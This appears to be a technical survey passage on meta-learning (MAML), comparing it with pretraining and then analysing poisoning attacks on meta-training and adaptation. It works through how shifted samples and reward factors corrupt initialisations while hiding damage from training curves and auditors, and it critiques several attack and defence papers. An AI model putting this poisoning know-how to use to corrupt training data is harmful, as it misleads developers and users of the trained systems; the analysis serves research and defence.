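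Earlier comparisons also used different networks for the two approaches. In *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and optimiser for both and trained every model until it stopped improving. They covered 21 few-shot benchmarks and measured each difference as an effect size, the gap between the mean accuracies divided by the standard deviation across test tasks. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. They then grouped the benchmarks by diversity, the average distance between tasks.

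| Benchmarks | Pretraining ahead | MAML ahead | No real difference | Average effect size where they differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.09 in favour of pretraining |
| High diversity | 6 | 18 | 18 | 0.11 in favour of MAML |

The counts refer to comparisons rather than benchmarks, since most networks appear twice, once with five inner steps and once with ten. Miranda and colleagues conclude that pretraining is slightly better when diversity is low and MAML when it is high. In most of their experiments, an effect size of 0.06 corresponded to one percentage point of accuracy, so both averages are less than two points.

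The evidence for diversity as the cause is weak. Of the 42 comparisons at high diversity, 18 come from a single data set, and most of those use the same type of network in different widths. Including the comparisons without a real difference lowers MAML's average lead to about 0.04. At low diversity, the averages are small, but individual differences are large in both directions. Pretraining led by up to 1.33 on textures and MAML by up to 1.04 on photographs of birds, although the two collections are almost equally diverse (0.129 and 0.120). Something other than diversity must determine which method does better there, so a developer should test both on the intended tasks.

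The best evidence for meta-training in reinforcement learning is still the kind that Finn and colleagues produced, where one update turned a useless half-cheetah policy into a good one and pretraining barely helped. The best evidence against it comes from Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*. Abbeel also co-invented MAML. They point out that researchers had mostly tested meta-reinforcement learning in simple environments with a narrow range of tasks. On three benchmarks that tested distinct tasks rather than variations of one, pretraining on many tasks and then fine-tuning did as well as meta-training or better, and was simpler and needed less computation.

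The disagreement probably comes from the tasks. A half-cheetah's observations don't indicate whether it should run forwards or backwards, so a pretrained policy learns a compromise that is bad for both. If the tasks look different, a single policy can distinguish them and learn each without compromise. Tasks that differ widely also share less structure that a few gradient steps can exploit. Meta-training should therefore help most when the tasks look alike but require different behaviour.

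*Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) examines a related problem, in which a policy learns to copy another from 1, 10, 25 or 50 demonstrations on three simulated robots. The paper recommends fine-tuning over meta-learning when there are many demonstrations, because fine-tuning avoids the computationally demanding meta-training. Training on many tasks together outperformed meta-learning on the same type of data, and also outperformed fine-tuning in most conditions. But the fine-tuned policy was pretrained on only one standard environment, so its weaker results are due to its data at least as much as its method.

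### Applications in 2026

Most recent applications involve many similar tasks with little data for each. Tang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Prediction for Pulsar Noise with Long Short-Term Memory Network*, use MAML to predict timing residuals, the differences between the expected and observed arrival times of radio pulses from pulsars, which are rapidly rotating stars. In their main example, they train a recurrent network on pulsars that rotate about 113 and 188 times a second, then adapt it to faster ones, at about 542 rotations a second, using 10% of that group's data. They report accurate predictions on the faster groups. The network needs about 17 megabytes of memory and 18 milliseconds per prediction.

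Two details of the method matter when judging that accuracy. The inner update, as printed, sums the gradients of all the training groups, so the groups share one adapted network, whereas MAML would adapt a separate copy to each group. Tang and colleagues also interpolate linearly between irregular observations to get one value per day. Many daily values are then easy to predict from the previous two, so the method's accuracy must be compared with that of simple extrapolation.

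Eldeeb and Alves (2026), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for 6G Communications*, apply MAML to simulated wireless networks whose conditions and objectives change. In one problem, three drones collect data from 15 sensors and must keep the data fresh while limiting the sensors' transmission power. MAML learns the initialisation of a network that estimates the value of each action, rather than of a policy. Such a network can learn from recorded experience, so training needs no new trajectories for each inner step, but the result depends on the quality and variety of the recordings.

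#### Language models that learn while they read

Meta-learned initialisations have recently been used in language models. A standard transformer uses all the preceding text to process each new token (a word or part of a word), so the computation per token grows with the length of that text. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) limit the model to looking back 8,000 tokens. To retain earlier information, the model keeps training on the text as it processes it, which stores information in its parameters.

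Each text is a task. The model predicts a batch of about 1,000 tokens and then takes a gradient step on its errors, so a text of 128,000 tokens gives 128 inner steps. Each batch serves as query samples when the model predicts it, and then as support samples when the model learns from it before predicting the next batch. The outer update minimises the average loss over all the batches, so the result after every inner step counts, not just the last one, as in MAML++.

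Tandon and colleagues also tested whether the meta-learning itself mattered. They used a small model without attention, which predicts each token from only the one before it. When they trained its initialisation in the ordinary way and updated it only at test time, it did little better than with no updates. With a meta-learned initialisation, it did nearly as well as a transformer with access to the whole text. The architecture and the inner updates were the same in both cases, so this is a clean comparison between meta-training and ordinary pretraining. Miranda and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between MAML and pretraining in their one test with GPT-2, an older language model. A small benefit is more likely to go unnoticed when the model can already use its context than when the updates are its only memory of earlier text.

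At full size, the model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. Its loss stayed below that of a transformer with full attention as the texts grew to 128,000 tokens, while the recurrent models in the comparison fell behind. At that length, it was also 2.7 times faster than full attention. The gains in loss are small, however. In a model with 760 million parameters and limited attention, adding test-time training lowered the loss from 2.827 to 2.805. Because the model compresses what it reads, it may also fail to recall a particular detail from early in the text, even if its average loss is low.

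The choice of layers falls between ANIL and BOIL. The inner update is limited to the last quarter of the network, where it changes only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Updating the attention layers as well made the outer training unstable. Each block that adapts also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed during reading, to protect what the model learned in training.

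## How altered samples move the initialisation

Anyone who alters the samples used in meta-training can move the initialisation. How far and in which direction it moves depends on whether the program uses the altered samples in the inner update, the outer update or both.

### From a sample to the initialisation

The meta-gradient for one task is (I − αH)∇L(θ'). An altered query sample changes only the gradient ∇L at the adapted parameters θ'. An altered support sample acts less directly, by moving θ' and possibly also changing the Hessian H, which determines how much of the query gradient reaches θ. If the program draws a separate batch for the Hessian, as in the algorithm of Fallah and colleagues, an altered support sample changes only θ', and an altered sample in the Hessian batch changes only H.

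The effect also depends on which part of the sample is altered. In linear regression with one input x and target y, the loss ½(θx − y)² has slope x(θx − y) and curvature x². A false target changes only the slope, while a false input changes both. In a neural network, even a false target can change the curvature, because the Hessian includes the prediction error times the second derivatives of the network's output. For a policy, multiplying the support rewards by a constant scales the estimated gradient and its derivatives by the same factor. It also affects the query trajectories, as does any change to the support rewards.

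Influence functions estimate how trained parameters would change if one sample were removed, using gradients and Hessians instead of retraining. *Evaluating Data Influence in Meta Learning* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) extends them to methods such as MAML. A query sample needs only one stage of calculation because it appears in the outer loss. A support sample needs two. The first stage estimates how removing the sample would shift the adapted parameters and thereby change the query loss, and the second estimates how the initialisation would respond to the changed loss.

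In their experiments they trained MAML, removed some of the tasks, and compared retraining from scratch with editing the parameters by the estimated influence. On Omniglot, the retrained model reached 79.1% accuracy and the edited one 78.0%. A cruder estimate, which ignores that the adapted parameters θ' depend on the initialisation, produced a model with only 54.2%. On MiniImagenet the figures were 30.7%, 26.7% and 22.1%. An auditor who ignores this dependence can therefore badly misjudge a task's influence. The accuracies are weaker evidence that the full estimate is right, because the comparison doesn't include the unedited model, which might have scored just as well.

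### Shifting the target of one task

The difference between support and query samples is easiest to calculate for a single task with loss ½a(θ − c)², which has curvature a and its minimum at c. Suppose that during training an attacker moves the target by s in the support samples and by q in the query samples. After the inner update, the distance from the true target is

θ' − c = (1 − αa)(θ − c) + αas.

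Training settles where θ' reaches the false query target, c + q. Setting θ' − c equal to q gives

(1 − αa)(θ − c) = q − αas.

The left-hand side is also the error that remains when a user later adapts θ on clean samples, since a clean inner update multiplies the starting error by 1 − αa. The final error is therefore q − αas. For a shift of ε, there are three cases, shown here with numbers for αa = 0.9 and ε = 1:

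| Samples shifted in training | Error after clean adaptation | Error of θ before adaptation | Error after clean adaptation, in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | −αaε | −9 | −0.9 |
| Query only | ε | 10 | 1 |
| Both | (1 − αa)ε | 1 | 0.1 |

When only the query samples are false, the inner update in training is clean and removes 90% of any error in θ. θ therefore has to lie 10 away from the true target to leave an error of 1 after the update. The user's clean update is the same, so it also leaves an error of 1.

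When only the support samples are false, each inner update in training ends 0.9 too high. Training offsets this by lowering θ to −9, so the adapted model is correct as long as the support samples are false. On clean samples, the updates no longer overshoot but θ still starts at −9, so the adapted model ends 0.9 too low.

If the support and query samples share the same shift, the inner update takes the model most of the way to the false target, so θ only has to move by 1. One clean adaptation step then removes nine tenths of that error, leaving 0.1. Plain training on the shifted data would also settle 1 too high and have the same error after one clean step. In this example, MAML is therefore no more vulnerable than plain training to a consistent shift, but shifting only the query samples leaves ten times as much error.

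To exploit that difference, an attacker has to control whether altered samples end up in the support set or the query set. Few-shot image programs commonly split a task's examples between the two at random. If the attacker shifts a fraction p of the examples before the split, both sets move by pε on average and the final error averages (1 − αa)pε. Targeting one set is easier with trajectories, because the meta policy produces the support batch and the adapted policy produces the query batch later. An attacker who can tell the two rounds apart can alter just one.

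A user can reduce the damage by taking more clean steps than training used. In the example, a second step cuts each error to a tenth, so the query-only error falls from 1 to 0.1. If αa were 1, a single clean step would undo any error in θ. These results depend on the loss having one minimum and constant curvature. The losses of deep networks have neither, so the factor of ten illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate the effect of an attack on a real model.

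### A reward factor acts like a false step size

An attacker may multiply rewards instead of shifting targets. Suppose this multiplies every inner gradient during training by a factor δ, where δ = 1 means no attack. The inner update becomes θ' = θ − αδ∇L(θ), and the bracket in the meta-gradient becomes I − αδH. Since the user adapts on clean samples with step size α, the attack has the same effect as training with step size αδ and testing with α.

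The equivalence also holds for a policy when the inner update uses raw returns, because the estimated policy gradient is then proportional to the rewards. Multiplying the query rewards of every task by the same positive factor only rescales the meta-gradient, which has the same effect as changing β and doesn't change where the meta-gradient is zero. Applying a factor greater than 1 to only one task gives that task more weight and moves the initialisation towards its solution.

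The earlier example with a shallow and a steep task shows how much a false step size can matter. The shallow task has curvature 1 and its solution at 0, the steep task has curvature 9 and its solution at 10, and α is 0.1. Under attack, exact MAML weights the two solutions by (1 − 0.1δ)² and 9(1 − 0.9δ)². The loss in the table is the summed loss after one clean inner step with the original α.

| Reward factor δ | Initialisation θ | Clean loss after adaptation |
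|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.51 | 23.12 |
| 0.9 | 2.82 | 5.54 |
| 1 (no attack) | 1.00 | 4.05 |
| 1.02 | 0.70 | 4.09 |
| 1.11 | 0.00 | 4.50 |
| 1.22 | 1.01 | 4.05 |
| 1.5 | 6.04 | 15.49 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 32.85 |

At δ = 2 the initialisation moves from 1 to 9, and the clean loss is about eight times as high. The doubled step covers 20% of the distance to the solution on the shallow task. On the steep task it covers 180%, so the model overshoots the solution by 80% of the original distance. Because 80% of the distance remains on both tasks, the inner update no longer reduces the steep task's loss by a larger proportion than the shallow task's, and training settles at 9, where plain training would.

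At δ = 1.02, θ moves by 0.3 but the loss rises by only about 1%. The unattacked θ is at the minimum of the clean loss, where the slope is zero, so the extra loss grows with the square of the displacement. The damage doesn't rise steadily with δ. At a factor of about 1.11, the inner step solves the steep task exactly, which moves θ to 0. At 1.22, θ is almost back at its unattacked value, so the attack has almost no effect. Reducing the rewards by 10% raises the loss by 37%, more than three times as much as increasing them by 10%.

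The table assumes that training converges. The earlier worked example used β = 0.5, and at δ = 2 that outer step size would make θ swing further from 9 with each update. Training would converge only with β below about 0.31. An attacker who uses a large factor may therefore make training fail visibly instead of corrupting it unnoticed.

The factor can move the initialisation without changing the average inner gradient. Suppose it is 0 for a randomly chosen half of the inner updates and 2 for the rest, so that it averages 1. Plain training with small steps would settle where it did before, because the random factors average out. In MAML, each task's weight contains the square of (1 − αδρ), where ρ is the task's curvature, and varying the factor raises the average of that square even though the average of (1 − αδρ) stays the same. The steep task's weight rises from 0.09 to 7.38, while the shallow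 task's rises only from 0.81 to 0.82. The initialisation moves to 9 again.

The extra weight is α²ρ³ times the variance of the factor, the same form as the term Collins and colleagues derive for small support sets, where chance differences between samples change the inner step in the same way. Computing the Hessian on a separate batch with its own random factor would prevent the shift here, because the two factors would vary independently and each would average 1. This remedy is exact only for quadratic losses, because with other losses noise in the support samples still causes the compositional bias described earlier.

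### Why standardised returns cancel a uniform factor

The attack with a constant δ depends on the program using raw returns. Many programs standardise them first by subtracting the batch mean μ and dividing by the batch standard deviation σ. Returns of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If an attacker doubles them to 4, 8 and 12, the standardised values stay the same, so the policy update doesn't change.

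Implementations add a small constant κ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. For a return R and any positive δ, the result is

(δR − δμ)/(δσ + κ) = (R − μ)/(σ + κ/δ).

The factor remains only in the term κ/δ, which is negligible unless the returns in the batch are almost identical or δ is extremely small. Developers standardise for a different reason, which is that very large values make the policy update too aggressive and very small ones make it vanish, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. The book describes the same step in recent language model training, where the program samples several answers to one prompt and normalises the rewards within that group. A uniform factor cancels there too.

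The MAML implementation in garage, a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, standardises advantages by default. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than a baseline predicted, so a change in the scale of the rewards cancels out only if the baseline scales with them. A baseline fitted by least squares to the altered returns does this, but a value network trained on clean rewards does not until it has learned from the altered ones. An attack that starts partway through training could therefore have a temporary effect.

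Whether standardising cancels a scaling factor also depends on which batch supplies the mean and standard deviation. ProMP's *Source code for meta_policy_search.samplers.meta_sample_processor* fits the baseline and computes the advantages separately for each task, and can optionally standardise them. If it does, a factor applied to the rewards cancels even if it differs from task to task. For E-MAML, the same file standardises rewards across all the tasks in the cycle. Suppose two tasks each have rewards of 1 and 3, which standardise to −1 and 1. If the attacker triples the second task's rewards, standardising across both tasks gives −1 and −0.33 for the first task and −0.33 and 1.67 for the second, so the better reward in the untouched task is now below average.

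Standardising does not protect against an attacker who alters only some of the episodes in a batch. If the attacker triples the lowest of the three returns above, the batch becomes 6, 4 and 6, and the worst episode ties for the best. Standardising also does not remove the effect of a negative factor, which reverses the sign of every standardised return and makes the policy adapt away from its best actions. Before estimating the effect of a reward factor, an auditor should therefore check whether the code standardises returns, which batch it standardises over, and whether the attacker can alter some episodes differently from others.

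### Whether MAML is a natural target

Each inner update in MAML depends on very few samples, the program keeps collecting samples throughout training, and a single initialisation serves every later task. These are common-sense reasons to expect MAML to be easy to poison, but most of the concern they raise applies to other learners as well.

If a task has five support samples, one false sample contributes a fifth of the inner gradient. Any method that learns from five examples depends similarly on each one, including a nearest-neighbour classifier with no meta-training. The effect on the initialisation is much weaker because the outer update averages over tasks. With 20 tasks per cycle, the false sample has a hundredth of the total weight, as it would in an ordinary training batch of 100.

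Some samples matter far more than the average. When Ren and colleagues removed the most influential samples first and retrained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from about 40% to 25%. Removing samples at random lowered accuracy less. They point out that influence scores could also guide adversarial attacks. However, their experiment deleted helpful samples rather than planting false ones, and influential samples exist in ordinary learning too.

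In MAML particularly, random errors in the support samples can shift the initialisation systematically, as the factor that alternates between 0 and 2 did. But a small support set doesn't always make an attack worse. In the regression version of the two-task example, ten support samples per task put the clean initialisation at about 6.6. An attack with δ = 2 moves it to about 9.5 and raises the loss after adaptation by 38%, whereas with unlimited samples the same attack multiplies the loss by eight. The relative increase is smaller with ten samples because the noise had already removed most of MAML's advantage.

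An attacker has repeated chances to alter the samples of any reinforcement learner that trains on its own experience. Supervised MAML on a fixed data set collects nothing new, so an attacker can corrupt the data once, before training starts. A meta policy needs more rounds of collection than an ordinary policy: for each task, one for every inner update and one for the outer update. With garage's default of 20 tasks and one inner update, each cycle uses 40 batches of episodes. With three inner updates, it would use 80.

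Continued sampling brings in clean data that can undo an attack, so more opportunities to attack don't necessarily mean more damage. In the single-task example with a = 9, α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, each outer update covers 4.5% of the remaining distance to the point where training would settle. Ten cycles of a query-only attack with ε = 1 leave an error of 0.37 after clean adaptation, compared with 1 if the attack continued until training settled. Ten clean cycles afterwards reduce the error to 0.23. A sustained attack is therefore much more effective than a brief one in this example, and an attack near the end of training leaves less time for recovery. A deep network might instead settle in a different local minimum and never return.

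**One shared initialisation.** This reason is not specific to MAML either, because any pretrained model passes its faults on to everything built from it. Fine-tuning on clean data can repair a pretrained model, just as clean adaptation repairs most of a consistent shift in the single-task example. MAML differs when the attacker corrupts only one side of training. The outer update then sets θ to offset the inner update, and the user's clean inner update either fails to correct the error or no longer needs the offset.

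Such damage can also be harder to see in MAML than in an ordinary model, because a good initialisation may perform badly before it adapts. In the two-task example, the attack with δ = 2 raises the clean loss after adaptation from 4.05 to 32.85 but reduces the summed loss before adaptation from 365 to 45, so an auditor who scored the initialisations without adapting them would choose the corrupted one.

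## Attacks on the rewards of a meta policy in training

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists reward attacks on ordinary reinforcement learning going back to 2019. The targets include single agents, learners that use recorded data, groups of agents, and agents that train a shared policy without pooling their data. Work on meta policies is much scarcer. The main study of attacks on MAML's training rewards is a 2022 paper by Li, Lei and Zhu, with code in *Attack MetaRL*. They conclude that an attacker can seriously damage learning with little effort. Their code extends *pytorch maml rl* (Deleu, 2018), a reproduction of Finn and colleagues' control experiments. They test the attack on a point moving in 2D navigation tasks and a half-cheetah that has to run at a given speed.

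### What the attacker can change

The attacker sees the trajectories that the learner samples during meta-training and multiplies their rewards by the reward factor δ before the learner uses them. The attacker does not change the tasks, states, actions or the learner's program. It adjusts δ during training, using only the trajectories that the learner collects anyway.

The inner attack changes the rewards of the support trajectories and therefore the inner update. If the program uses raw returns, multiplying these rewards by a constant δ has the same effect as training with step size αδ instead of α. The outer attack changes the rewards of the query trajectories. A constant positive factor only rescales the meta-gradient, but a negative one trains the initialisation to minimise the return after adaptation. The combined attack changes both sets of rewards.

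### The attack as a game

Let V(θ, δ) be the average return after adaptation (the objective of SG-MRL) when an inner attack multiplies the support rewards by δ.

Li and colleagues describe the attack as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other gives the best response. The attacker commits to δ. The learner responds with θ*(δ), the initialisation that maximises V(θ, δ). The attacker wants a low clean adaptation performance, V(θ*(δ), 1), and to lower it by gradient descent would need the slope

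∇_θV(θ*, 1) · dθ*/dδ.

Both factors are hard to obtain. The first requires clean adaptation, which the learner doesn't perform while under attack. The second is how the result of the whole training process would change with δ. Estimating it requires either retraining for several values of δ or computing second derivatives of V, which already depends on the gradient of the return through the inner update.

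A minimax problem avoids this:

min over δ of max over θ of V(θ, δ).

The attacker now minimises the same quantity that the learner maximises. At the learner's best response, the slope of V with respect to θ is zero, so dθ*/dδ drops out of the calculation. For one inner step on raw returns, the remaining slope is the average of

α ĝ · ∇J(θ'),

where ĝ is the support gradient before the attack and ∇J(θ') is the query gradient. The learner computes both during normal training, apart from the factor δ, which the attacker knows. This explains how the attack can run alongside training without extra interactions with the environment. It also shows that altering rewards isn't enough by itself. To choose δ in this way, the attacker must know or estimate the learner's gradients, which is a strong assumption.

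The replacement changes the attacker's goal, because harming adaptation on altered rewards differs from harming adaptation on clean ones. The example with a shallow and a steep task shows the difference. In the following table, the learner's own loss is the summed loss after the altered inner step, and the clean loss is the loss a user gets after an unaltered step.

| Reward factor δ | Initialisation θ | Learner's own loss | Clean loss |
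|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.00 | 28.80 | 32.85 |
| 1 (no attack) | 1.00 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| 0.5 | 7.51 | 33.89 | 23.12 |
| 0 | 9.00 | 45.00 | 32.85 |
| −0.24 | 9.27 | 48.60 | 34.82 |
| −39.56 | 9.98 | 1,225.60 | 40.34 |

The attacker learned the last two factors in the navigation experiments below. Changing the factor from −0.24 to −39.56 makes the learner's own loss 25 times as high but raises the clean loss by only 16%. The clean loss can't exceed 40.5 here, because θ always lies between the two tasks' solutions.

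The minimax objective does have one advantage for the attacker. At δ = 1, the clean loss is flat, so its slope does not show which way to move δ. The learner's own loss is steep there and rises as δ falls.

For an outer attack, the substitution can fail completely if the attacker judges success by the altered returns. Suppose the best possible return is −10. Multiplying by 2 turns it into −20, which looks like a success but leaves the policy unchanged. Multiplying by −1 would make the learner seek the worst behaviour it can find, but the altered returns would be high and positive, so an attacker who minimised them would avoid this more damaging factor.

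### Intermittent and Persistent attacks

Li and colleagues propose two ways to learn δ. In the Intermittent Attack, the attacker keeps δ fixed while the learner trains for many cycles and comes close to its best response. The attacker then updates δ once and repeats the process. In the Persistent Attack, both sides update throughout training, but the attacker takes smaller steps so that the learner can roughly keep up. This avoids the waiting, but if δ changes too fast, the slope used to update it no longer describes the effect on a learner that has fully responded.

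They prove that the attacker can reach an ε-first-order stationary point, where the slope of the attacker's objective is at most about ε, within O(ε⁻²) iterations. They call the resulting attack "optimal", but a better attack may exist even where the slope is small. In the two-task example, an attacker who starts at δ = 1.2 climbs to δ = 2 and stops there. One who starts at δ = 1 lowers δ past zero and keeps lowering it indefinitely unless something limits δ.

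A rate of this kind also depends on the learner. The gradients have to change smoothly with θ and δ, which for a policy requires conditions similar to those in the SG-MRL theorem. The learner must also be able to find a response close to the best one. In minimax problems without concavity, the usual assumption is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

‖∇_θV(θ, δ)‖² ≥ 2μ (max V − V(θ, δ)),

where μ is a positive constant and the maximum is over θ. It means that the gradient can vanish only where the return is the highest possible. The two-task example satisfies the condition for any fixed δ at which at least one task still has some weight. A neural-network policy generally doesn't, and the SG-MRL guarantee itself allows training to end at a poor local optimum. The result therefore supports the method on well-behaved problems, but it doesn't predict how much damage an attack will do to a deep network.

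The amount of data the attack needs depends on the number of samples in each iteration as well as the number of iterations. For a related game, *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) proves convergence in O(ε⁻²) iterations with O(ε⁻⁴) samples in each, or O(ε⁻⁶) samples in total. At that rate, halving ε takes 64 times as many samples.

### One-step results of the inner attack

Li and colleagues let the trained policies adapt on clean samples and recorded the return after one inner update. For the inner attack, the returns and the factors that the attacker learned were:

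| Training | Navigation: return | Navigation: factor | Half-cheetah: return | Half-cheetah: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | −10.9 | 1 | −63.4 | 1 |
| Intermittent Attack | −30.1 | −0.24 | −129.3 | 1.11 |
| Persistent Attack | −298.8 | −39.56 | −101.1 | 0.98 |

The unattacked navigation result is close to the −11.7 that Finn and colleagues reported, so the baseline is credible. Under the Intermittent Attack, adaptation still seems to have some effect, since Finn and colleagues' meta policy scored about −40 before adapting. The Persistent Attack was far more destructive. With at most 100 moves per episode, as in the original problem, a return of −298.8 means an average reward of about −3 per move or worse. Within the unit square that contains the goals, the squared distance to a goal is at most 2, so the adapted policy must have taken the point well outside the square.

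On the half-cheetah, the order is reversed and the Intermittent Attack is stronger, so neither schedule is consistently stronger. The Intermittent Attack roughly doubled how far the reward was below zero, while the Persistent Attack increased it by about 60%.

### Why the learner can appear to improve

In these experiments, the learner's loss could improve while clean adaptation performance stagnated or fell. During an inner attack, the loss is measured after the policy has been updated on altered rewards. Training can improve this loss by fitting θ to that false update, which the user will not repeat.

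The two-task example shows how far the learner's own loss can diverge from the clean loss. Suppose training has reached the clean solution, θ = 1, when an attack with δ = 2 begins. The doubled inner step overshoots on the steep task, so the learner's own loss jumps to 233.6. As training continues, θ moves from 1 to 9 and this loss falls steadily to 28.8, while the clean loss rises from 4.05 to 32.85. A developer who saw only the training curve after the initial jump would conclude that the model was recovering.

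An outer attack can distort the curve more directly, because the program calculates the loss from the altered query rewards. If a policy has a true return of −20 and the factor falls from 1 to 0.5, the recorded return rises to −10 although the policy hasn't changed. A negative factor makes a worse policy look better. With δ = −0.24, true returns of −40 and −100 become 9.6 and 24.

### Whether a minor effort is enough

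Two of the four learned factors, those for navigation, are hard to call minor. Both are negative, so they reward the point for staying away from the goal. One of them, −39.56, also makes the altered rewards almost 40 times as large. Anyone who knew the proper range of rewards could easily notice either attack, because the true rewards in this problem are never positive and multiplying them by a negative number makes them never negative.

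The half-cheetah results support the claim better, since the factors there were 1.11 and 0.98, and reward changes of 11% or 2% would be easy to overlook. But on raw returns they would change the effective step size by at most the same percentages, and it would be surprising if such small changes did so much harm. In the two-task example, δ = 1.11 raises the clean loss by 11% and δ = 0.98 raises it by about 1%. Deep networks can be more sensitive than this, but a policy that lost so much performance from a 2% change in α would be very hard to train even without an attacker.

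It therefore matters whether the code standardises returns, but neither the README of *Attack MetaRL* nor that of Deleu's original code mentions it. The results don't fit neatly with either possibility:

- With raw returns, the navigation results are plausible, because the more damaging factor is also about 165 times as large. The half-cheetah factors seem too close to 1 to explain the losses.
- If the program standardises the support returns of each task, any constant positive factor cancels, so 1.11 and 0.98 should have almost no effect. The two negative factors should then be equally harmful, since only their sign remains. But the navigation returns were −30.1 and −298.8.

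The learned factors alone therefore can't easily explain all four results. One possible explanation is that δ was much further from 1 earlier in training. Its final value is a poor measure of the attacker's total effort, and a policy may not recover after δ returns to a harmless level. Another possible explanation is that the training runs would have differed anyway.

The reported uncertainties can't rule out that second explanation. They come from testing a single meta policy repeatedly, so they measure how much its return varies between tests but not how much it would change with a new training run. The example commands in the README of *Attack MetaRL* train one policy with one random seed and test it on ten batches of 20 tasks. Running more tests on the same policy would not show whether the attacked run was unlucky.

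On the half-cheetah speed problem, both attacked returns fall between the scores of unattacked MAML in two other papers, −92.9 in the SG-MRL tests and −139 in those of Raghu and colleagues. A gap of 40 or 65 points between single runs is therefore weak evidence that the attacks had an effect on this problem, though the settings differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that they had none. In navigation, however, the Persistent Attack's return is so far from the normal range that ordinary variation is unlikely to explain it, although a factor of that size may simply have made training unstable.

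A better test would use perhaps ten training seeds per condition. It would also include policies trained with a fixed factor of 1.11 or 0.98, and unattacked policies with α changed by the same amount. If the fixed factors did no harm, the damage would have to come from how δ changed during training or from chance.

### A learner slower than the attacker

Li and colleagues also use the minimax approach as a defence. The roles depend on which side moves more slowly. When the attacker is slower, the learner has time to respond to each δ. When the learner is slower, the attacker has time to find the most harmful δ for each θ. The learner then approximately solves

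max over θ of min over δ of V(θ, δ),

which favours an initialisation that still adapts tolerably under the worst factor.

In navigation, the defended policy had a return of −11.5 after one inner update, almost the same as the −10.9 from clean training. After two updates, its return was −33.7, compared with −6.4 without an attack. On the half-cheetah, the defence failed under the combined attack. One good result out of three is weak support for a general defence, especially since it is again uncertain how much results vary between training runs.

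The objective itself may also be the wrong one, because it prepares the policy to adapt on altered rewards, while someone who trains on altered samples and later adapts on clean ones needs good clean adaptation. In the two-task example, suppose δ can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. A factor of 0.5 always raises the learner's own loss the most, so the defended learner settles at θ = 7.51, the same point where an attack with δ = 0.5 would have put an undefended learner.

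The defence helps if the attacker also alters the rewards during the user's adaptation. With δ = 0.5 in that phase, the loss is 33.9 from the defended start at θ = 7.51 and 110.7 from the clean solution at θ = 1. But if adaptation is clean, the defended start gives a loss of 23.12 instead of 4.05. The learner also has no direct way to know how fast the attacker is updating, and slowing down enough to be safe would lengthen training.

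### Later work and attacks during adaptation

No independent replication of these experiments appears to have been published by late 2026, and little work has followed up directly on the attack. *Meta Stackelberg Game*, which shares authors with the 2022 paper, uses meta-reinforcement learning as a defence instead of a target. It protects federated learning, in which many participants train one model without sharing their data. The defence policy trains in advance against simulated attackers, then adapts to the actual attack.

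*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studies a reward attack on meta-reinforcement learning that takes place after training. The attack targets the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which adapts by reading a record of its previous actions and rewards while its parameters stay fixed. Sasnauskas and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to study reward poisoning in meta-reinforcement learning, but they don't cite Li and colleagues' earlier paper.

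An ordinary trained policy doesn't use rewards to choose its actions, so changing them after training has no effect. A learner that is still adapting does depend on rewards, and so would a MAML policy making its inner updates after meta-training. False rewards at that stage would corrupt the adapted parameters for that task but leave the initialisation unchanged for the next one, so the damage would be less lasting than from an attack on meta-training.

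The simplest test is a five-armed bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among five options whose unknown average rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each episode lasts 500 choices. On 40% of the steps, the attacker alters the reward by adding an amount learned for each option. Sasnauskas and colleagues penalise the attacker if the vector of these five amounts has a Euclidean length above 3. The attacker can therefore shift all five rewards by about 1.34 each without penalty. This is more than the whole range of the true averages, so the attack is substantial, like the navigation attacks.

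The defence trains DPT against a population of attackers. Each attacker learns to reduce the true reward on one task, while DPT learns to predict the best action from the altered record. The table gives the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, so lower is better. Choosing at random would give an expected regret of about 167. In the attacked column, each method faces an attacker trained specifically against it.

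| Method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 ± 0.5 | 59.4 ± 5.2 |
| DPT with adversarial training | 13.0 ± 0.9 | 24.2 ± 1.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 ± 0.6 | 94.3 ± 3.8 |
| Robust bandit algorithm (crUCB) | 15.8 ± 0.5 | 82.5 ± 5.1 |

Thompson sampling is a standard bandit algorithm with no meta-training, and crUCB discards the highest and lowest rewards for each option before averaging. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals over ten replications of the experiment, so the evidence is considerably stronger than results from a single trained policy. The results show that altered rewards can mislead a meta-learner during adaptation and that adversarial training can prevent much of the damage.

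Meta-learning may help here, because the model learns from many tasks which rewards are plausible. Sasnauskas and colleagues give this as one reason their method does well on linear bandits, where the options share a common structure. Under attack, its regret on these bandits was about 2.5 with adversarial training and 71 without it. An algorithm designed for corrupted linear bandits had a regret of about 35.

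The advantage is smaller in a grid world with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other. An attack cut the average reward of ordinary DPT from 306.8 to 143.5. With adversarial training, the reward was 242.2 under attack but only 267.4 without one. Natural policy gradient, which trains a new policy for each environment, reached 228.9 under attack, but it needed 100 episodes, whereas the transformer adapted within one.

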